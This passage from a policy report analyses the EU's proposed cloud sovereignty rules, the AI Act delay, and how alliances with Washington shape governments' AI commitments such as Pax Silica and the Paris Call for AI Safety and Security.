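| 2 | Allowed, if the supplier can prevent foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Staff and technical support must also be in the EU | A full list of components, checks of foreign source code and a plan for replacing foreign products | Independent auditors, then a national authority |
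| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Staff must be EU citizens | As at level 2 | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Not allowed | Sensitive data may never leave the EU | No foreign control over how the software develops | As at level 2 |

At level 1, the lowest level, a foreign-owned supplier must guarantee that its home country doesn't require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. China has had such a rule since 2021 and the United States has not, so level 1, though it looks neutral, would probably keep out Chinese providers while admitting American ones.

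Level 2 is the most contentious for American companies. A supplier subject to the CLOUD Act would have to show that its legal, technical and organizational measures prevent foreign access to customers' data. For example, it could let customers hold the encryption keys, so that it has no readable data to hand over. This works well for stored files but less well for AI models, which usually have to process data in readable form. The supplier would also have to show that its foreign owner can't make it enforce another country's sanctions, unless European law permits them. A subsidiary can promise this, but its parent company still has to obey American law. How many American services reach level 2 will depend largely on what auditors accept.

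Level 3 has an exception for companies from friendly countries. A country qualifies only if it protects personal data adequately, opens its cloud market and public contracts to European companies, and has no laws that could force a supplier to reveal data, interrupt a service or withhold advanced technology. The United States would probably not qualify because of the CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are plausible candidates because the Commission discussed its plans with them before publishing.

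None of the levels covers hardware, so a European company could run a level 4 cloud entirely on Nvidia chips. If America banned exports of those chips, the company would eventually be unable to replace them.

### How a ministry would choose a supplier

Within a year of the law entering into force, each government would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, policing, energy and health. It would assign level 2, 3 or 4 to each activity and repeat the exercise every two years. Other public bodies would need only level 1. The Commission could impose a different level if it considered a government's choice inadequate.

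Suppose that a justice ministry wants to move its court files to the cloud and receives three offers. The suppliers and prices are invented.

| Supplier | Level | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of an American company | 2 | €8 million |
| European company that uses licensed American software | 3 | €10 million |
| European company that uses European and open-source software | 4 | €13 million |

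The choice would go as follows.

1. The government considers how sensitive the files are, what harm would follow if a foreign state read them, and what would happen if the service stopped. It decides on level 3.
2. The ministry checks a public register of recognized services and rules out the American subsidiary.
3. It scores the other two offers. If the service counts as innovative, the score must include the supplier's contribution to European technology, but this criterion may not decide the contract. Say the ministry awards up to 60 points for price, 35 for general quality and 5 for the European contribution. The cheaper supplier gets 60 points for price and the other gets 46 (60 × 10/13). If their general quality is equal, 5 points can't close a gap of 14, and the cheaper supplier wins.
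4. If the files are already with the American company, the ministry has at most 12 months to move them.

The ministry pays €2 million a year, or 25%, more than it would have paid the American subsidiary. It would have chosen that subsidiary if the government had decided on level 2, so the risk assessment matters more than the competition between suppliers. If the only level 3 offer had cost €30 million, the ministry could have argued under Article 30 that the cost was disproportionate and bought an unrecognized service. The article doesn't set a figure for "disproportionate". A ministry may also ignore the levels when no suitable recognized service exists, or when a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable offers.

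Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking could voluntarily assess their dependence. The Commission could later require some of them to do so and to take measures to reduce the risk.

### Building data centres quickly

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of about 17% to 25% a year. Each country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". The government would carry out planning and environmental checks for the whole zone in advance and issue a general permit. Companies would need separate permits only for what the general one didn't cover, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to decide.

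The Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic projects if they met two of five criteria, such as supporting public services or using chips designed or made in the EU. So a project could qualify without using European chips, and the rules for the zones don't restrict who may build there. Ströbele Romero reports that critics, including the European Pirate Party, expect the large American companies to benefit most. Connect Europe (2026), an association of telecoms companies that supports the law, warns that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects. It wants faster permits outside the zones too.

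The Commission's draft forbids speculative reservations of land and power, and requires fair terms for everyone in a zone. Those rules would stop a large company from hoarding sites but not from building on them. If the EU reserved the zones for European companies, it would gain more control over its infrastructure but would probably miss its target, because the American companies have the most money to invest. The Commission has put growth first here. Others object to the target itself. Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) describes the measures needed to reach it as "intrusive market engineering".

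None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the proposal and can change it. In early November 2026, both were still working on their positions. Members of Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). They want the law to increase Europe's control over essential technology and help its companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Ministries probably won't have to apply the levels before 2028, because the two institutions still have to negotiate.

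### Too strict or too weak?

Critics attack the cloud rules from opposite sides. Writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large American technology companies, Peters (2026) argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the law would discriminate and divide the market. The Commission replies that its rules are the same for everyone and that companies from partner countries can qualify. That is true of the wording, but however good its service, an American company could meet the conditions for level 3 only if Congress changed American law or the company gave up control of its European business.

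The Commission has a stronger answer on fragmentation. Countries already set their own requirements for sensitive cloud services, and a supplier may have to meet each country's separately. Under the proposal, one audit would be valid throughout the EU. But each government would still choose which levels to require, so the market could remain divided even if every country used the same certificates. For example, a service good enough for Irish courts might not be good enough for French ones.

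Cost is harder to judge because the Commission's summary of the impact assessment gives no estimate of how much more European services would cost. The Commission expects the benefits to exceed the costs, mainly because suppliers would save on audits and governments would save through joint purchasing, shared data centres and open-source software. In April 2026 it awarded contracts for its own cloud services to four groups of mostly European providers, and it said it was satisfied with their quality and prices, according to Ströbele Romero. The Commission has reason to praise what it bought under a policy it is promoting, but the purchase at least shows that European companies can supply a large institution.

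Advocates of sovereignty consider the proposal too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. The draft treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security problem, with risks assessed case by case, and requires more than level 1 only for work that affects public order. A city library or a ministry of culture could keep buying American services. If most public spending requires only level 1, European providers will gain few new customers.

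The Commission probably chose the term "public order" for legal reasons. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement requires the EU to open many public contracts to companies from other countries in the agreement, including the United States, but allows exceptions for public order. A rule that simply preferred European companies would be easier to challenge. The draft also lets the Commission change the levels without a new law and requires it to review them at least every 18 months. The Commission could use this power to tighten the levels or, under American pressure, to loosen them.

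The procedure gives some countries more influence than others. A supplier applies to the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment, which for several large American companies is Ireland or Luxembourg. Other countries then have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle disputes. If the Commission could not, a government that depends on taxes and jobs from American technology companies could decide how strictly to judge them.

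### Giving up on the frontier?

The EU's plans for its own advanced AI have become less clear. In February 2025 the Commission announced "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training the most capable, or "frontier", models. The June 2026 proposal also supports frontier AI projects. Those with at least three participating countries could receive public computing time, and the EU would at least match what the countries contributed, as far as its capacity allowed.

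By September the emphasis had changed. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special adviser on industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, argued that Europe should spend less effort competing with American and Chinese frontier models and more on using AI in industry. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed in a speech on 16 September, arguing, according to Ströbele Romero, that Europe doesn't have to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it.

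This is reasonable economic policy, because a factory that uses a foreign model well can become more productive than one that waits for a European model. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI, while middle powers usually concentrate on areas that suit their industries or societies. But the strategy assumes that Europeans will keep their access to the best foreign models, which the suspension in June had just given them a reason to doubt.

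Von der Leyen still wants European computing capacity for security reasons, and the tender for the gigafactories remains open, so the EU has so far retreated from frontier models mostly in speeches. Cancelling the gigafactories or using them mainly for industrial applications would be better evidence that it has given up frontier models to pursue growth.

### The delay to the AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess borrowers, grade students or support the police. They also include AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

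In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to postpone these duties. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on the 29th. The largest group of duties had been due to apply about five weeks later.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
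|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those makers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot also took effect in August 2026 as planned, but companies with existing systems got a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

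Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, must provide technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of these serious risks.

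The EU therefore postponed rules about ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring software, and kept those most relevant to the catastrophe in the two-interest model. China has done nearly the opposite, with binding rules on what chatbots may say and only guidance on loss of control. But the EU's choice is weak evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe, because the strictest duties it kept fall mostly on American companies. Few European companies train models large enough to be covered, whereas the postponed high-risk duties would have affected thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers.

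### Standards, competitiveness or American pressure?

The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards organizations had missed their original deadline in 2025. The AI Act requires "appropriate" human oversight, for example, but leaves standards to specify what a company should build and test. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without a standard, it has to interpret the law itself and risk a fine if the authorities disagree.

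This explanation fits the choice of which duties to delay well. The EU postponed those that relied on missing standards, but not those for general-purpose models, whose makers had had a code of practice since July 2025. The explanation fits the final dates less well. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin soon after the standards were ready, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council made these dates fixed, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they also suggest that lawmakers weren't in a hurry.

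Concern about competitiveness explains why the EU chose a delay rather than temporary guidance. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Omnibus was also part of a broader campaign to reduce the burden of EU law on business, which covered fields such as environmental reporting, where AI standards played no role. However, the Commission refused the companies' request to also pause the duties on general-purpose models.

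That refusal is also evidence against American pressure as the main cause. If the Commission had wanted to please Washington, it would have postponed the duties that fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and other American laboratories, but those took effect on time, during a dispute over tariffs. American companies gain something from the delay, since many of them sell hiring and credit software in Europe. Pressure could also work less visibly, through lenient enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and its use of that power will be a better test of American influence than the timetable.

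The missing standards are the best explanation for which duties the EU postponed, and competitiveness for why it was willing to accept such a long delay. People whom a faulty system rejects for a job or a loan will lack the protection of these rules for 16 months longer than planned, though European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

### Where member states disagree

EU governments have argued for years about how far to exclude American cloud companies. When the EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a common certificate for cloud services, France wanted to reserve the highest grade for companies not subject to foreign law, as its national scheme does. Countries including the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden objected that this would raise costs and reduce choice. The EU still hasn't adopted the certificate.

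The four levels allow a compromise because France could assign level 3 or 4 to many activities and Ireland could assign level 2 to the same ones. That postpones the argument until the risk assessments, when the Commission would have to decide whether to overrule a government that chose a low level.

Countries also have different economic interests. A country with large cloud companies of its own, such as France, gains customers from strict rules, while a country that hosts American companies could lose investment. Germany's large manufacturing sector wants good AI quickly, whoever makes it. Germany's national strategy is to build on existing industrial strengths, according to Chatham House, while France wants to become an AI "powerhouse" with pioneering research in selected fields. The German government's annual digital summit had digital sovereignty in its title in 2025 but focused on AI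 in 2026. Opinions can also change quickly. The Dutch government had objected to French plans, but in March 2025 the Dutch parliament passed motions calling for less dependence on American cloud companies.

These differences affect which international limits on AI Europe could support. A cap on training frontier models would have little direct effect on most EU countries, because their companies don't train any, though France would have to consider Mistral. But a cap could also leave the existing American and Chinese laboratories as the only suppliers for years. If Washington and Beijing also agreed to keep their strongest models at home for security reasons, European industry would lose the access that von der Leyen's strategy depends on. European governments might then oppose an agreement that made them safer, unless it also guaranteed them access to the models.

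## Technology alliances and the choices of America's partners

Europe's plans to depend less on American technology will take years, even if they succeed. Until then, European governments, like those of Japan, India and the Gulf states, have to decide how closely to follow the United States on AI.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the military version of this choice in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state in an alliance fears both abandonment, where its ally leaves or fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, where the state is drawn into the ally's quarrels over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk increases the other. If a government promises full support, its ally is less likely to leave but can take more risks because it counts on that support. Keeping its distance helps the government stay out of the ally's quarrels but gives the ally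 a reason to drop it.

The balance depends largely on which side needs the other more. Snyder thought that America's European allies had little reason to fear abandonment during the Cold War, because Washington couldn't let Western Europe fall under Soviet control. Partners have less protection against being cut off from technology, because Washington can withhold chips or a model for a few weeks without ending an alliance, and partners have few other suppliers.

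### Abandonment and entrapment in AI

In June 2026, the American company Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model and a related model, Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the US government had banned foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company cut off everyone. The government then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, but foreign customers, including those in allied countries, had to wait until it lifted the controls at the end of the month.

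Washington said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the government had been careful with releases to keep friends and partners from being attacked, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That may well be true, but allies feel almost abandoned when one country takes a safety measure alone and applies it by nationality.

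A dispute over ordinary chips is a good example of entrapment. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Court papers showed that American officials had earlier told the Dutch that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape new American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it had stepped in because of poor management. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers ran short of parts. In November the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control.

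Partners can also be hurt by a dispute with China that Washington then eases without them. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* describes how American officials gathered seven partners on 12 December 2025 to reduce "coercive dependencies" in technology. In the same week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China.

### What Washington offers

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to promote, and the government can back them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. A country that buys a package gets a working system quickly but depends on American suppliers for every layer.

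In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The UAE promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States and to tighten its rules against passing chips on to others. Six months later the Commerce Department allowed G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

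Washington has also signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with individual allies, first with Britain in September 2025, then with Japan and South Korea. These are non-binding plans for joint research and investment. Sweden signed one in 2026. The activist article *Pax Silica* quotes a speech in which Sweden's foreign minister listed the deal alongside joining NATO and a defence agreement with the United States. Such deals guarantee little, and Washington suspended the British one after three months because of trade disputes, including over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

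The broadest offer is Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, it began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and had 25 signatories by August 2026. Ten of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined in June, according to techieray in *Ctrl+AI+Reg* (2026).

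The *Pax Silica Declaration*, in the Government of Lithuania's English copy, commits signatories only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" when it comes to AI technology. The signatories also recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies. A member therefore moves closer to the American side of the dispute with China but gets no guarantee against abandonment. India evidently noticed the lack of a guarantee. Techieray reports that the United States had to reassure it about an AI "kill switch" during the June summit, while foreigners were still cut off from Anthropic's models.

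The EU joined at the same summit, three weeks after the Commission published its sovereignty package. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to "tech sovereignty". Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to digital sovereignty, which he says leads countries to duplicate each other's investments, according to Brussels Report (2026). Both sides can sign because the declaration doesn't settle whether Pax Silica supports digital sovereignty or replaces it. For the EU, signing is a sensible hedge, because it keeps the EU close enough to Washington to retain its access while it prepares for the possibility of losing it.

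Pax Silica had delivered little by late 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds few tangible outcomes. The exceptions include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. In early December, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still questioned how Washington would pay for a proposed $250 million fund and the $50 million Panama project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippine government therefore has to defend the alliance before it can point to any benefits.

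In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology from unauthorized transfer or misuse. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). News of the signing came out on 16 November, the same day as the new American licence rule for chips, which covers Singapore even though it signed the declaration.

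### Britain's refusal in February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, 61 countries signed it, including China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada. The United States and Britain refused. Britain's refusal was the more surprising because it had hosted the first AI Safety Summit only 15 months earlier.

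The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The government pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesperson for the prime minister denied that Britain was following Washington.

Critics suspected this. Britain was hoping to avoid American tariffs, and its AI Safety Institute relied on American companies for early access to their models. A Labour member of parliament told the Guardian that Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US", and worried that the companies might stop cooperating with the institute if Britain looked too restrictive. Later that month the same newspaper reported that ministers had postponed a promised law on the most powerful models, partly to align with the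 Trump administration. The delay is better evidence than the refusal, because Britain put off a safety measure of its own. But ministers also wanted to attract AI companies, so the pursuit of growth could also explain the delay.

Britain's wish to stay close to Washington probably decided its refusal to sign, though the official explanation has more merit than critics allowed. The statement dealt mostly with access, inclusion and sustainability, and a government that cared about dangerous capabilities could fairly call it thin. But Britain signs many imperfect declarations, and this one was not binding. Governments usually respond to a thin text by asking for more, and they rarely break with nearly all their friends over one.

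That doesn't mean the alliance forced Britain's decision. Canada, Japan, Australia and Germany also depend on American protection and technology, and they all signed. The United States doesn't seem to have punished them for it. Japan and Australia were among the founders of Pax Silica ten months later. Canada was left out, but it was also in a bitter trade dispute with the United States.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

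On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, to agree on a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

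The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six governments that evening, so the Dutch list is the evidence for the British and Japanese signatures. Britain's signature is plausible because, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

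The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. But the United States did not boycott the meeting, since Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions.

The signatories promise the following:

- Governments, researchers and developers will work on a common framework for testing frontier models. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on risks such as loss of control. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive.
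- Developers will disclose known risks and support independent testing "where appropriate". They will build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use, a stage that China's chatbot rules leave alone.
- Governments and companies will share warnings of serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to report dangers.

The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Companies must comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government decides how strict its standards are. The French group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the most useful part, but no outsider has to check that they work.

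The Paris Call deals with the security questions that Britain had said were missing from the 2025 statement. If Britain did sign, that supports its original explanation. It would also be consistent with the alliance explanation, because signing had become less risky, since Bessent was at the meeting and Trump was by then open to some guardrails.

### Do alliance ties matter apart from views on risk?

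If ties to Washington determined what governments say about AI, its closest partners would avoid the initiatives that the United States avoids. The table shows how ten governments responded to four initiatives.

| Government | Paris statement, February 2025 | Pax Silica, by June 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Leader | Signed | No |
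| Britain | Refused | Member | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Signed | Member | Signed | Signed |
| Australia | Signed | Member | Signed | No |
| India | Signed | Member | Signed | No |
| Germany | Signed | Member | No | No |
| Finland | Signed | Member | No | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | No | No | Signed |
| France | Signed | Through the EU | No | Signed |
| China | Signed | No | No | No |

The pattern is loose. Finland has a long border with Russia and strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, yet it signed both Paris documents. Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration about a week apart. Most Pax Silica members did not sign the Paris Call, but neither did most countries, and some governments may simply not have been invited or not have decided.

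These documents are also poor tests because they commit their signatories to so little. In the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States promoted at the June summit, 35 governments supported "pro-growth" regulation. Bahrain and Japan signed both that statement and the Paris Call without contradicting themselves, since neither text requires them to pass or repeal a law.

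The influence of alliances is clearer where partners gave something up. In 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, which cost their companies sales in one of their largest markets. G42 cut back its ties with Chinese suppliers before it received its American chips. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes a similar influence on Britain, which wants its own AI companies to grow but is retreating from strict competition enforcement against the dominant technology companies, which Washington supports.

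None of these decisions required a particular view about losing control of AI. A Dutch minister who thought the danger was nonsense would have faced the same American requests about chipmaking machines. So alliance ties affect AI policy independently of views on risk, most visibly in decisions about whom to trade with. But the Dutch and Japanese governments also had their own worries about China's military, which are another explanation for the chip restrictions. There is much less evidence that alliance ties change what governments will say or sign about safety, and most of it comes from Britain in 2025.

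### When ties help an agreement and when they block it

If the United States accepted a limit, many of its partners would too. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. The United States nevertheless signed the summit's statement on trustworthy AI, along with China and 84 other countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The statement contained no binding commitments, so it is weak evidence of American leadership, but it suggests that Washington objects to being bound and that both partners and rivals will join a text it can accept.

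Partners would matter more for an enforceable limit. Enforcing a cap on computing power requires counting chips, and the countries that make chips and the machines used to produce them are mostly American partners. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. G42 designed it to reassure Washington that the chips won't reach China, but inspectors could use something similar to check a limit on training. Beijing would be unlikely to trust a system run by an American alliance unless it helped run the system.

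If Washington opposes a limit on AI, a partner may refuse it even while believing that it would make the world safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a safety agreement at 2 points and its access to American chips and models at 40. If it sees a 10% risk that signing would end that access, the expected loss is 4 points and it refuses. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 0.8 points and it signs. The government fears AI equally in both cases and differs only in how likely it thinks Washington is to cut off access. The ban on foreign users in June 2026 will have made a cutoff seem more likely to many governments, even though the ban was not meant to punish anyone.

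A partner with guaranteed access could judge a limit on its merits without worrying about losing its supply. Washington has little reason to offer such a guarantee, because the uncertainty gives it influence.

The alliance can also make it harder for Washington to secure a cap on computing power when it wants one. The UAE has planned a huge campus and promised to finance data centres in America in the expectation of future chip deliveries. A cap would undo that bargain, and the UAE could threaten to withdraw its money or turn to Chinese suppliers. The more chips Washington promises its partners, the more governments it would have to compensate before it could agree on a cap with Beijing.

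## What the cases share, and whether these interests are only means to power

Governments in China, the United States and Europe have accepted losses for goals other than preventing a catastrophe or beating a rival. The table lists the clearest examples. The last column reflects how much the government gave up and whether another motive explains the choice equally well.

| Government | Interest | What it gave up | Strength of the evidence |
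|---|---|---|---|
| China | Regime security | Speed in releasing chatbots, and companies' money for filters and tests | Good on the motive, but the loss was small |
| China | Digital sovereignty | Computing power, by turning away most of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed | Strong on the loss, moderate on the motive, because the limits also protect Chinese chipmakers |
| China | Growth | Strict duties in its draft chatbot rules | Weak, because companies could not have met some of them and Beijing also wanted to catch up |
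| United States | Growth, through revenue and a trade truce | Part of its lead in computing power, by licensing H200 sales | Moderate, because Nvidia lobbied for the same decision |
| EU | Growth | 16 months of protection from faulty hiring and credit software | Moderate, because the technical standards were also late |
| EU | Digital sovereignty | Nothing yet, though ministries could pay more for cloud services | Weak until the proposal becomes law |
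| Britain | Alliance management | A promised law on the most powerful models, which ministers postponed | Moderate, because ministers also wanted to attract AI companies |
| Netherlands and Japan | Alliance management | Sales of chipmaking machines to China | Strong on the loss, moderate on the motive, because both also worried about China's military |

The two rows about H200 chips are the hardest to reconcile with a race model, because Beijing turned away computing power that Washington was willing to sell.

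However, these sacrifices mostly didn't affect the most advanced models. China exempts research from its chatbot rules and let in some H200s for training. The US held back its Blackwell chips. The EU has kept its tender for huge training centres open, although its leaders talk about concentrating on industrial uses. So the cases show that these interests can outweigh a modest loss of position, but not that any government would give up its place at the frontier for them.

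The cases also provide little evidence of how much protection from catastrophe a government would trade away. Only Britain's postponed law addresses this directly, and nobody knows how strict it would have been.

The governments also fear different things. Chinese leaders worry about their own citizens and American suppliers, European leaders about an ally, and American leaders about investors and voters. An offer of chips might therefore win over the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but not China.

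### What national AI strategies emphasize

A handful of governments is too small a sample to show what is typical. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers analysed the latest flagship AI strategies of 56 countries, using x.Machina, a database of AI policies that they co-founded. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their method doesn't rely on keywords, so two strategies can score alike even if they use different words.

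They built two broader measures from these scores. One compares the weight a text gives to ethics and regulation with the weight it gives to growth and innovation. The other measures how much a text stresses practical results, such as better public services or data infrastructure. They also grouped the countries by their scores on all eight themes and found four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
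|---|---|
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented, with more on climate and data | United States, Australia, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Little on any of the themes | Finland, UAE, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

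The clusters do not match alliances. China is in the same cluster as Japan and India, two of its rivals, while EU members are spread across all four clusters. If governments wrote their strategies mainly to side with Washington or Beijing, we would expect allies' strategies to be more alike.

But the eight themes cover only one of the four missing interests, growth. They leave out political control, digital sovereignty and alliances, as well as national security. That is partly why China and Japan can be grouped together even though only China makes chatbots pass a political test.

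A low score also doesn't mean that a government cares little about AI. The UAE is in the cluster of governments that say least, yet it has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. Scores also depend on which document is used. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

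*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) records which goals appear in 74 national strategies, counting updated versions separately. Building national capacity appears in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59, but human rights appear in only 23 and national security in 15. Faveri and Bhasin caution that governments may put their security plans in separate documents, as Canada did with its defence industrial strategy.

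Many of the countries that aim at "becoming an AI leader" probably want a strong industry at home or a good position in their region, rather than gains relative to the United States or China, which most of them have no prospect of overtaking. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub. Faveri and Bhasin also recorded only whether a goal appears, so a single sentence counts as much as a whole chapter. Their numbers measure how widely governments profess economic goals, not what any government would give up for them.

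### CERRE's comparison and conflicts inside one government

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, relies on one expert's reading of laws and plans instead of scores. Its author, the law professor Pierre Larouche, compares China, the United States, the EU and a group of "middle powers" that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. He finds the same six groups of objectives in all of them:

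- preventing harm
- protecting fundamental rights
- promoting innovation
- supporting industry
- managing AI's effects on society
- national security and digital sovereignty.

Governments differ in which objectives they put first. Larouche finds that rivalry with China is the main driver of American policy, while Chinese policy reflects a long commitment to state-led development. He argues that for the EU and the middle powers, AI is worth more as an input to the whole economy than as a prize in itself. On this reading, the two-interest model fits the United States better than any of the others.

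Larouche's categories hide some of what is in dispute. He groups digital sovereignty with national security, so his scheme can't show whether governments want sovereignty for its own sake. He has no category for regime security, although he quotes the legal scholar Anu Bradford's view that economic development and social stability are central to the survival of China's leadership. He also finds concern about lost jobs largely absent from Chinese policy, but he overlooks the call in the AI Plus guidelines to assess risks to employment.

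Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services in Europe, were among the CERRE members that supported the project. CERRE says these members are not responsible for its contents, and Larouche does recommend enforcing competition law in the digital sector, which large technology companies are unlikely to welcome.

The report is most useful on conflicts inside the United States. Larouche notes that selling advanced chips to China conflicts with the administration's Action Plan. In summer 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and the White House then tried to achieve much the same effect as the ban by executive order.

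The states have also given up safety rules for growth. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill on frontier models in 2024 to protect innovation, and the state passed a lighter law the next year. In May 2026 Colorado rewrote its AI law after objections from industry and the federal government, dropping the duties to manage risks and assess impacts.

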